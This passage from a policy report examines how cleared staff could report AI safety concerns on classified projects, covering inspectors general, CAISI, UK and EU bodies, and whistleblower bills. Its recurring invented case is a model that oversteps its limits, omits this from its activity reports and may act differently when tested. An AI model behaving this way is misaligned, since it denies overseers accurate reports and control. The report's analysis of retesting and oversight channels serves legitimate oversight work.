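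An AI complaint could easily fail in the same way. An engineer who cannot take logs out of the compartment may have little to show an investigator in the first two weeks, and the agency's own records may omit the reported behaviour. The engineer can reduce this risk by identifying the relevant records and leaving out guesses about the programme manager's motives, since the finding about the model doesn't depend on them.

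One of the two ineligible complainants had accused a defence contractor of using Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified products for sale to foreign militaries. The complainant's employer did not qualify as part of the intelligence community, so Fox's office had no authority to treat the complaint as an urgent concern. The office referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. It could turn away an AI company's employee for the same reason.

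The seven cases show that an urgent-concern complaint is not guaranteed to reach Congress, even when it alleges serious misconduct. They do not show that the office rejects good complaints, because the summaries are too short to tell whether Fox decided correctly, and some of the allegations may have been weak.

### Split jurisdiction

Twelve inspectors general oversee the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community. They meet in a forum that the IC IG chairs, but the forum has no authority over its members. If two offices cannot agree on who should handle a case, section 3033 sends the question to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned, one of whom may be responsible for the programme in dispute.

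The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) acknowledges that these arrangements have "often proved insufficient", partly because of limited staffing and poor information-sharing. In 2019 Congress told the IC IG to set up a system of monthly notices about whistleblower complaints made to other intelligence inspectors general. More than six years later, the IC IG still gets only manually compiled reports from the few offices that take part, which arrive too late or with too little detail to meet the legal requirement.

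The lack of a shared system matters more for AI than for timesheet fraud, because several agencies may use versions of the same commercial model. Suppose an NSA engineer and a CIA analyst each notice that the model hides its mistakes, and each complains to a different inspector general. Each inspector general might take the problem for a local fault. If the two offices compared the complaints, they could see that the problem lies in the model, but nothing in the present system makes such a comparison likely.

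Fox has asked Congress to let the IC IG issue binding coordination procedures, set deadlines for sharing finished reports and name a lead office when several offices have jurisdiction. He also wants his investigators to have the power to execute warrants and make arrests, which they currently lack. The coordination powers would probably be more useful for AI complaints, since most will depend on technical evidence and may involve no crime.

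Better coordination between intelligence inspectors general would not help staff at CAISI or a military logistics command, whose own inspectors general may have little experience of highly classified programmes. The IC IG has begun evaluating how well departments outside the intelligence community can handle classified information and oversee intelligence activities, but has not published any results.

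### How much inspectors general know about AI

By 2019, the intelligence community's inspector general had chosen AI as a subject for review and begun consulting government experts, academics and companies, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). By late 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General was running a series of reviews of the department's use of AI, including its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024).

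The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 told intelligence agencies to adopt AI and required their inspectors general to audit progress within two years, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024). The resulting audits focused on whether agencies were adopting AI and what was slowing them down. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that the FBI had published an AI policy and set up an ethics council, but that a shortage of money and trouble hiring were slowing adoption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general also looked for barriers to faster adoption and made ten recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025).

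The IC IG's audit of ODNI found some barriers to faster adoption and made no recommendations, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). None of the IC IG's 12 ongoing projects in March 2026 had AI as its stated subject, although one was an inspection of an unnamed sensitive programme.

These audits taught the offices something about how agencies buy and manage AI, but did little to prepare them for the engineer's case. An investigator there would have to read model logs, rerun tests and judge whether the model was concealing something or had made errors. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office had the deep technical expertise to test the safety practices of a centralised AI project, and noted that few people have experience in both AI and auditing.

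Section 3033 allows the IC IG to hire consultants at daily rates up to the top of the GS-15 grade, the highest on the general federal pay scale, and to pay public agencies or private organisations for studies and analysis. But leading AI companies pay their researchers far more. Even a willing expert would need a clearance, which can take months to obtain, while the credibility review lasts 14 days. A list of experts who already hold clearances would therefore help more than a larger budget.

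Federally funded research centres could supply some of the experts an inspector general would need. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* discusses centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have experience with AI and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. It also notes that they already work with the agencies responsible for testing frontier models. This is a drawback as well as an advantage for an inspector general, because a centre might have to criticise one of its own customers.

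OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies. The company also plans to test tools that would let reviewers trace the inputs and outputs behind decisions made with AI, and said the oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence. OpenAI argued that manual oversight cannot keep up with systems that work at machine speed, which is probably right for large volumes of logs. But OpenAI also sells models for use on classified networks, so an inspector general investigating one of those models would need tools from somebody else.

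### Who has proposed an AI inspector general

As of October 2026, no bill in Congress appears to create an inspector general for AI. A Senate bill summarised in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require audits and reports from existing inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office. A House discussion draft, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has sections on CAISI, audits by independent organisations and protection for whistleblowers.

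The closest legislative model is a bill to create a permanent inspector general for fraud, accountability and recovery in the Treasury. Nextgov's *Sessions introduces bill to set up a new Treasury fraud watchdog* (2026) reports that Representative Pete Sessions introduced it in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8312* (2026) describes the office as "governmentwide", and a House committee has since sent the bill to the full chamber. This suggests that some lawmakers will accept a watchdog that works across departments, at least where public money is at stake.

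Hastings-Woodhouse has made the most specific proposal for AI. She recommended a specialist internal audit team for a centralised government project and suggested a special inspector general as one way to provide it. She cited as examples the special inspectors general for Afghanistan reconstruction and for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 bank rescue. Congress created each office to watch one large programme more closely than an ordinary inspector general could.

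### Four possible designs

The table compares three possible forms of an AI inspector general with an internal audit team that lacks an inspector general's powers. The entries for new offices depend on what Congress would write into the law.

| Design | Jurisdiction | Access to compartments | Technical staff | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit in an existing office | Same as the parent office; for the IC IG, programmes under the Director of National Intelligence | Already in law, but slow in practice | A few specialists, plus consultants | Investigate, subpoena companies, recommend changes, report to Congress |
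| New office for one project | The whole project, including contractors and borrowed staff | Could begin on the first day if the law requires it | Permanent specialists who know the project's models | Probably the usual powers of an inspector general |
| Special inspector general across departments | Classified AI work in any department | Needs a legal right that binds every department | A larger team shared between projects | The usual powers, and possibly the right to take over cases from other offices |
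| Internal audit team | One project's safety rules and risk management | Members work inside the project and are on its access list | AI safety and risk specialists | Test and criticise safety measures; a separate board decides whether to stop work |

An AI unit would be the quickest to set up. Section 3033 already lets the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) appoint any additional assistant inspectors general the office needs, subject to the Director's policies, so one of them could lead a team on AI. The Pentagon's inspector general could set up a similar team for military projects. The main obstacle is money. Without extra funding, an AI unit would be discretionary work, and in early 2025 the IC IG's office reported that it had delayed or deferred all such work because it lacked the resources to do more than Congress had specifically ordered.

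A new office for one project would know its subject better, because its investigators could follow a model from training to use and would not need to learn how it works after each complaint. The office would cover company engineers and borrowed scientists on the same terms as federal staff. But investigators who work beside the same team for years may come to share its assumptions and become reluctant to challenge it. The design also makes the most sense if the government runs one very large project. In 2026 classified AI work is spread across many agencies and companies, and a separate office for each project would use up the few available specialists.

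A special inspector general with authority across departments would fix the jurisdiction problem most directly. An NSA analyst, a CAISI scientist and an engineer at a military logistics command could all report to the same office, and investigators could see when complaints concerned the same model. But existing inspectors general would probably keep their powers, so Congress would have to decide who leads when a case falls under two offices. Agencies would also object to giving one office access to all their compartments, since a single leak or spy could then expose a great deal. The office could reduce that risk by admitting investigators to one compartment at a time, for a particular case.

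The internal audit team in Hastings-Woodhouse's report would have the most relevant technical skills. It would check whether staff follow the project's safety rules and whether those rules work. She compared it to a team at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's safety methods could fail. The audit team would receive reports of dangerous capabilities at the same time as project leadership, and its members could sit on the panels that review technical disagreements. She suggested staffing it with people from independent AI testing organisations and risk managers from other dangerous industries.

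A team like this could probably settle the technical question in the engineer's case faster than any outside investigator, because its members would already have access to the logs and know how to read them. But an internal team has no automatic duty to inform Congress, and project leadership could ignore it unless the law protects it. To address this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or forbid major steps, such as training a larger model. She also suggests that Congress give the audit team the status of a special inspector general, which would give the team statutory powers of its own.

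### What an inspector general can change

An inspector general's findings can produce quick results when managers accept them. The IC IG acted on information from its hotline and inspected the ODNI office responsible for keeping essential work going in an emergency, ahead of the State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. The inspectors made nine recommendations, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. ODNI's chief operating officer agreed with them and made several corrections before the speech. Inspectors could similarly examine an AI model before an agency expands its use.

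Other work takes much longer. In April 2022 the intelligence committees asked three inspectors general for a joint review of the relationship between the NSA and US Cyber Command. Two of the offices carried out separate reviews, and the IC IG combined the results in a report dated October 2024. An agency could replace an AI model several times in two and a half years. At the end of March 2026, agencies had not fully carried out 84 of the IC IG's recommendations.

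A manager who disagrees with an inspector general's recommendation can usually keep the project running during the dispute. The inspector general can tell the intelligence committees, which puts pressure on an agency that needs their support for its budget. But the committees cannot switch off a model either, and they may lack the expertise to decide who is right.

For the projects that exist in 2026, the best first step is probably to set up an AI unit in the IC IG's office and another at the Pentagon. Both units would have cleared experts on call and a duty to share complaints about the same model with each other. They would need money but not a new inspector general. A special inspector general across departments would cover more people but would take longer to create. Whichever design Congress chose, investigators would need a secure place to rerun the engineer's tests, and people who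 could tell whether the model was deceptive or the log was faulty.

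## Reporting to a government AI safety institute

Government AI safety institutes employ people who may be able to tell whether a model's apparent deception is real or the result of a logging error. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is the AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test leading companies' models, often before release. But neither has a legal role in handling classified complaints or the power to force an agency or company to hand over evidence.

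### The two institutes in late 2026

FedScoop noted that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the institute exists by executive decision, the administration can change its duties without a vote in Congress.

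CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites a NIST figure of more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models.

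The agreements with those three companies cover classified tests, so some of the testers must hold clearances. NIST's page does not give the number of cleared testers or mention whether CAISI has its own secure rooms and networks. CAISI may rely on facilities at the Defense and Energy departments, with which it coordinates. The page lists no way for an employee to report a concern, and its only listed contact is for media inquiries.

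CAISI is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

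The UK institute is a research organisation inside its department, with no statute of its own and no regulatory powers. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily. Its job advertisements have required basic background checks for all staff and higher clearances for some posts, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It is therefore probably better placed than CAISI to handle some classified work. Like CAISI, it does not appear to have a reporting channel for employees of AI companies.

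### Why send a report to testers

The proposals in Congress for reporting AI dangers to CAISI or its parent department mostly concern companies. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have them report to the Commerce Secretary. In his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran argued that the government has no clear way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Letting individual cleared staff report to the same place would extend reporting to cases where the company, or the agency it works for, does not report the problem.

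The argument for doing so is technical. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent finished its task. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by reading every step. The engineer in the invented case has found this kind of problem. The model's activity reports look normal, and the oversteps appear only in the logs.

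A model tester would know to ask whether the tasks contained clues that they were tests, whether the logging software had dropped some entries, and whether the behaviour continued when someone reworded the instructions. CAISI has experience with problems close to the engineer's, and its research blog has covered models that cheat on evaluations of AI agents.

### The invented case at CAISI

Suppose the engineer takes the finding to CAISI under the law as it stood in late 2026. The report would have to pass through seven stages:

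1. First contact. The engineer could approach a member of CAISI's staff and mention only that a classified concern exists. CAISI is free to listen, but nobody there has a duty to reply.

2. Access. Even a cleared CAISI scientist would have no need to know about the programme, and CAISI has nothing like the IC IG's statutory right to compartmented records. Federal law does protect intelligence staff and contractors who make lawful disclosures to an employee designated by the Director of National Intelligence or the head of their agency. One of those officials might be able to designate a CAISI scientist, but both may be responsible for the programme in question.

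3. Evidence. CAISI can't subpoena the company or demand logs from the agency. Its agreements with developers cover the testing they have agreed to, which may not include a version adapted for a classified customer.

4. Retesting. CAISI would need the adapted model, the surrounding software and enough computing power on a suitable network. It has no right to any of them.

5. Judgement. CAISI's staff could write up what they found and how sure they were. This is the work they do already, and it needs no new authority once they have the evidence.

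6. Referral. CAISI could send its finding to the agency or to an inspector general, provided the recipient has the necessary access. It has no statutory duty to inform the intelligence committees, and no procedure like the one that carries an urgent concern past an agency head. If it simply told the agency, the report could end up with the programme manager.

7. Remedy. CAISI could recommend a fix or a pause. It could not order either.

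To retest the model, the testers would give it the same tasks in two settings, one that looked like a test and one that looked like ordinary operation, and compare how often it overstepped its limits. They would also check its activity reports against the raw logs. If the model oversteps in one task out of 100, about 300 independent runs in the ordinary setting give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 runs, so a short demonstration arranged by the programme manager could easily show no overstepping.

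CAISI might have the commercial version of the model under an existing agreement. It could then test that version for the same behaviour without access to the compartment, as long as nobody disclosed classified details to prompt the test. A positive result would be useful evidence, but a negative one would not rule out the behaviour in the classified version, because the changes the company made for the classified programme could be the cause.

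### Objections to using an institute

Both institutes depend on companies' goodwill. A developer that lets CAISI test its models might share less if CAISI also took complaints from the developer's staff, and this would weaken CAISI's ordinary testing. This drawback is real but hard to estimate, because neither institute has tried taking such complaints. On a classified project, the agency that bought the model could also refuse to cooperate, regardless of what the company wanted.

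CAISI's place in the government is a more serious problem. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings, while others thought the arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and money. A warning might reach a senior official faster, but that official could be the person who ordered the expansion of the programme that the warning was about.

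The same article said that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The article doesn't say that CAISI reports to this force. If CAISI did, a complaint about an intelligence or military model would go to officials who also have responsibilities for the agencies using such models.

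CAISI also stopped releasing its test findings in 2026. It still publishes some material, such as guidance that NIST has announced under CAISI's newest name on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. But general guidance is less likely to embarrass a department than a bad result for a particular model.

An institute may have a stake in the project too. If CAISI had tested the engineer's model before the agency adopted it, a report of hidden behaviour would also imply that CAISI's tests had missed something. Its staff might investigate more eagerly, or they might defend their earlier work. Giving the report to a separate team that had not tested the model would reduce this problem. CAISI's official duties also include helping to secure US dominance of international AI standards and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation, which fit poorly with being a neutral complaints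 office.

Neither institute can investigate reprisal. If the programme manager removed the engineer from the access list, CAISI could confirm that the engineer had been right about the model, but it could not make the manager explain or reverse the removal. The engineer would need an inspector general or a court for that.

### What the 2026 bills would change

Supporters of an institute route can answer most of these objections by saying that Congress could add the missing powers, though the main bill to put CAISI into statute doesn't add them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let it conduct both classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. As introduced, the bill denies its director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The bill has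 no procedure for complaints from individuals and no protection from reprisal, and the centre would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

One clause of the bill would help with referral, because the director could send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy without going through the Commerce Department. Both bodies still answer to the President. The bill also requires annual reports to the House science and Senate commerce committees, but these cover budgets and general trends, and neither committee usually receives intelligence complaints.

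The bill's confidentiality rules protect companies but do not mention hiding an individual reporter's identity. CAISI could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. These rules would encourage companies to share test results. But in the engineer's case, if CAISI confirmed the hidden behaviour using data the company had supplied, a regulator might be unable to act on that data.

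The centre's money and staff would remain limited. The bill authorises $20 million a year and lets the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal pay rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the budget to $100 million and lifting the limit on experts, but withdrew both amendments, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 after adding work on standards for AI agents and research into how models reach their outputs. Both additions would help the centre examine hidden behaviour.

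Other proposals deal with incident reporting:

| Proposal | Who reports | Recipient | Difficulty in the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Volunteers in industry, research and government | A national database run by NIST or a research institution | No provision for classified flaws or reprisal |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Commerce Secretary | The company has to decide to report |
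| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | CAISI | The company has to decide to report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers and operators | Department of Homeland Security | May not cover a model adapted for one agency |

The first of these bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety or security, even if nobody has been harmed. This suits the engineer's case well, since it would cover a model that exceeds its limits and omits this from its reports. But a shared database is unsuitable for secret information, and the bill gives NIST three years to report to Congress on how the programme is working.

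Moran's bill would require much faster reporting. Companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones, according to PYMNTS. This would give the engineer's company a strong reason to report the finding, but it would not help if managers decided that the logs were faulty or feared losing the contract.

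The AI Kill Switch Act is the only proposal in the table that combines incident reporting with a power to act on the reports. Covered companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing. The oversteps meet that condition because the engineer saw them in ordinary operation. The bill also covers only expensive systems offered to third parties, and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The classified version might fail that test even if the company's main product passed.

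The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. If CAISI received reports under such a law, its parent department could act on them. But according to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill's threshold for a catastrophe is about as high as the one in California's SB 53, so the engineer's evidence would probably not meet it.

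Some of the strongest proposals would give model access to the NSA instead. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). It would also require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A House bill introduced on 10 November, the American AI Security Act, would have the NSA review models for at least 30 days and would generally require developers to carry out its recommendations before release. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argued that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported.

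The NSA can keep the material secure, and mandatory access would remove the dependence on companies' goodwill. But the NSA also uses advanced models in its own operations, so an engineer working on an NSA programme would gain little from a rule that sent safety reports to another NSA office.

None of the bills had become law by the end of November. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of 17 September, the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills from the Science Committee. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and that Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting.

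To make CAISI a full recipient of reports, Congress would have to give it a right of access to compartments and company records, a secure place to hold reports, a direct route to the intelligence committees, investigators for reprisal cases, and some protection for its director from dismissal. These changes would make CAISI much like an inspector general with a testing laboratory. It would be simpler for an inspector general to receive the complaint and for Congress to require CAISI to lend cleared testers, who would work under the inspector general's authority and report their findings to that office. This would not solve the shortage of experts, but it would avoid creating a second complaints office.

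### The UK list of prescribed persons

UK law offers a simple way to authorise a specialist body to receive workers' disclosures. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers can make protected disclosures to "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, whom ministers list by order. They include the Health and Safety Executive for workplace dangers and the Information Commissioner for data protection. A worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's remit and that the information is substantially true, while disclosures to a newspaper must meet much stricter conditions to be protected.

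The law covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Harm to national security alone is not enough. A British engineer could therefore report a model that might disable a hospital's power supply, but would find it harder to report one that only produced unreliable intelligence.

As of 2025, the list did not include the AI Security Institute. Ministers could add it without a new Act of Parliament, and an employee of an AI company could then report an unclassified concern to the institute with legal protection. The listing would not give the institute the power to demand records or punish the employer. A worker who suffered reprisal would have to bring a claim in an employment tribunal.

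Listing the institute would achieve little for classified material. A disclosure loses protection if the worker commits an offence by making it, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many unauthorised disclosures by government staff and contractors an offence. The protected-disclosure scheme also excludes staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The government would have to authorise disclosures to named, cleared people at the institute before the listing could help anyone on a secret project.

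Britain already has a legal gateway of this kind. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets people give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, for the purposes of the commissioner's work, even if other rules restrict its disclosure. Most AI safety concerns would fall outside the commissioner's remit. Parliament could create a similar gateway for the AI Security Institute, but the institute would also need to be independent of ministers, as the commissioner is.

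### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Union has gone further in accepting reports from individuals. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for people with a professional connection to the companies that make these models. They can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act in any official EU language and exchange encrypted follow-up messages with officials, all without revealing who they are. EU whistleblower protection has applied to reports of such breaches since 2 August 2026.

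Unlike CAISI, the AI Office can act on a good report by demanding documents from a company, evaluating a model, and requiring the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The tool shows that an AI regulator can accept technical reports directly from employees, but no one can judge how well it works until the AI Office publishes results.

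The encrypted EU channel is still no use for reporting the engineer's classified finding. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's whistleblower directive leaves laws on classified information in place. Encryption protects a report from interception, but it does not make it lawful for the recipient to receive classified information.

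An employee who found the same hidden behaviour in the commercial model, using only unclassified tests, could reasonably report it to the AI Office if the company sold that model in the EU and the behaviour suggested a breach of the AI Act. An American employee might still struggle to enforce European protections against a US employer.

### Why a foreign institute cannot take US secrets

A tester at the UK institute may hold a high British clearance and know more about the model than anyone at CAISI, but US law still treats that person as unauthorised unless the US government has approved the release. The Espionage Act applies to company engineers as well as officials and has no exception for allies. It carries heavier penalties for passing defence information to a foreign government with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help the foreign country. Under 50 U.S.C.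 783, which also has no exception for allies, US government employees commit a crime if they give classified information to someone they know represents a foreign government, unless the President or the head of their agency has specifically authorised it.

The two governments regularly exchange classified information, but officials with release authority decide what to share. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI's director share information with similar institutes outside adversary countries. That permission would belong to the director, and nothing in the bill overrides the rules on classified material.

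The engineer's lawful course is to report to an authorised US recipient, who can ask for permission to consult the British testers. In some cases the recipient may not need to share any secrets. If officials approved an unclassified request to check whether the commercial model behaves differently during tests, the UK institute could run that check on its own copy without learning that a classified programme existed.

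## The 2025 Senate AI whistleblower bill

An engineer who reports to an authorised recipient can still lose their job for it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would let people who work on AI bring a legal claim against an employer that punishes them for reporting. The bill is ten pages long, deals almost entirely with employment, and does not contain the words "classified", "clearance" or "inspector general".

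### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate bill forbids an employer to punish a worker for "any lawful act" of the following kinds:

- giving information to the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress
- starting, testifying in or helping with an investigation or case by one of those agencies, the Justice Department or Congress
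- giving information to a supervisor, or to someone else at the company whom the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct

The bill does not protect workers who go to a newspaper or a campaign group, or those who refuse to do dangerous work. Airline staff are protected when they refuse dangerous work, and in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) count this among the strengths of aviation law. If the engineer in the invented case declined to approve the model's next version, the company could argue that it was punishing the refusal and not the report.

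The bill would bar an employer from directly or indirectly dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a whistleblower, or discriminating against them "in any other manner". The ban would continue after the job ends, so a company could not warn the rest of the industry against a former employee.

The bill also applies well beyond AI developers, because it defines an "employer" as any person engaged in commerce who pays the worker. A military contractor that runs another company's model would count. Many such employers do classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, to deploy AI on highly classified military networks, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026).

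### How a worker would enforce it

A claim would go through these steps:

1. Complaint. The worker complains to the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows the procedure that Congress created for airline workers in 2000, which allows 90 days to file.
2. Notice. The Labor Department tells everyone named in the complaint, including the employer.
3. Proof. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.
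4. Court. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury.
5. Remedy. A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Under the bill, a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The six-year time limit given in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the lawsuit, not the complaint. The bill sets no deadline for the complaint, so the airline workers' 90-day deadline would probably apply. A worker who spent six months looking for a lawyer with a clearance might be too late to complain.

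Being able to go to court matters because the Labor Department can be very slow. The department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and Wilson and colleagues report that another three years passed before he gave a deposition. Under the Senate bill, a worker in his position could have gone to court after six months.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive a worker's rights under the bill, and neither can an agreement that forces disputes into arbitration, where there is no jury and usually no public record. The sponsors had in mind AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements, which discourage staff from going to the federal government, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

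### What "lawful" means for a classified report

The bill protects only lawful acts, and whether disclosing classified information is lawful depends on other laws, chiefly the Espionage Act. Members of Congress do not go through background investigations, but the executive branch still applies the need-to-know rule to them. A senator on the agriculture committee therefore has no general right to the details of a secret AI programme. If the engineer described the logs to that senator, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and the bill did not apply.

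A lawyer for the engineer could argue that Congress would be unlikely to protect disclosures to "any Member of Congress" if it thought some of them were crimes. This argument is weak because the clause would still have broad effect if it covered only unclassified disclosures, and courts seldom read an employment law as implicitly changing a criminal one.

Congress has written more precise whistleblower laws, with two kinds of limit that the Senate bill lacks. The civil service statute protects some classified disclosures to Congress, but only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. The law against reprisal in the intelligence agencies names the intelligence committees and their members, and does not mention other members of Congress.

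The bill's list of recipients also suits classified work poorly because it omits the offices that can lawfully receive a classified report. The table applies the list to the engineer's finding.

| Recipient | Does the bill cover a report to them? | Could the engineer lawfully give them the classified finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Company supervisor on the access list | Yes | Yes |
| Company executive without access | Yes, if the executive appears able to act | No |
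| Senior officials at the agency that bought the model | Doubtful, since they are neither the employer nor clearly regulators | Yes, if they have access |
| Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) | Unclear | Yes |
| Intelligence committees | Yes | Yes, through the urgent-concern procedure |
| Other members of Congress | Yes | Generally not |
| The Commerce Department's AI testing institute | Doubtful, since it does not regulate | Only if officials grant access |

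The entry for the IC IG is the most troubling. The office regulates nobody and its investigators cannot make arrests, though a court might still treat it as a law enforcement agency. Existing law already forbids reprisal against intelligence staff and contractors who report to an inspector general, but it leaves enforcement to the President, while the Senate bill offers a jury trial and double back pay. An engineer who followed the rules and went to the IC IG might therefore have less protection under the bill than a colleague who took an unclassified concern to any senator.

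The complaint to the Labor Department is also a disclosure. The officials who handle it would normally have no need to know about the programme, and the airline procedure requires the department to give the employer the allegations and the substance of the evidence. The engineer would therefore have to explain the dismissal without saying what the report was about.

The bill would be more useful for unclassified concerns, such as those covered only by the confidentiality terms of the June 2026 executive order. Its ban on waivers would help an employee who lawfully told a senator about such a concern if the company tried to enforce its own nondisclosure agreement. The ban would not cancel the agreement that every clearance holder signs with the government, because the bill creates no right to disclose classified information.

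Even where the bill applies, it protects whistleblowers from retaliation but doesn't create a channel for their reports. It doesn't require anyone to receive a report, reply to it, examine the model or tell Congress. The Labor Department would decide whether the company retaliated against the whistleblower, and could award back pay without anyone having investigated the safety concern. The bill also has no procedure for sending classified material securely.

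### Federal agencies as employers

A scientist employed by the NSA would almost certainly have no claim under the bill. An "employer" has to be a "person", and courts usually presume that this word in a federal statute excludes the federal government. Courts also allow claims for money against the government only where Congress has clearly waived its immunity. The bill's drafters evidently did have government uses of AI in mind, since their definition of AI mentions an "agency business process".

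Adding agencies to the bill's definition of an employer might not be enough. The whistleblower law for nuclear workers lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an employer, but in 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Michael Peck, an inspector at the commission, because the law had not clearly waived the government's immunity.

Another bill, S. 874, would fill a gap in S. 1792 by protecting contractors' staff when a federal employee orders the reprisal. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate agreed without objection to consider the bill, and it was on the House's floor list for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America. But existing protections for contractors' staff mostly exclude work for intelligence agencies, so S. 874 might do more for an engineer at a military logistics command than for one on an NSA project.

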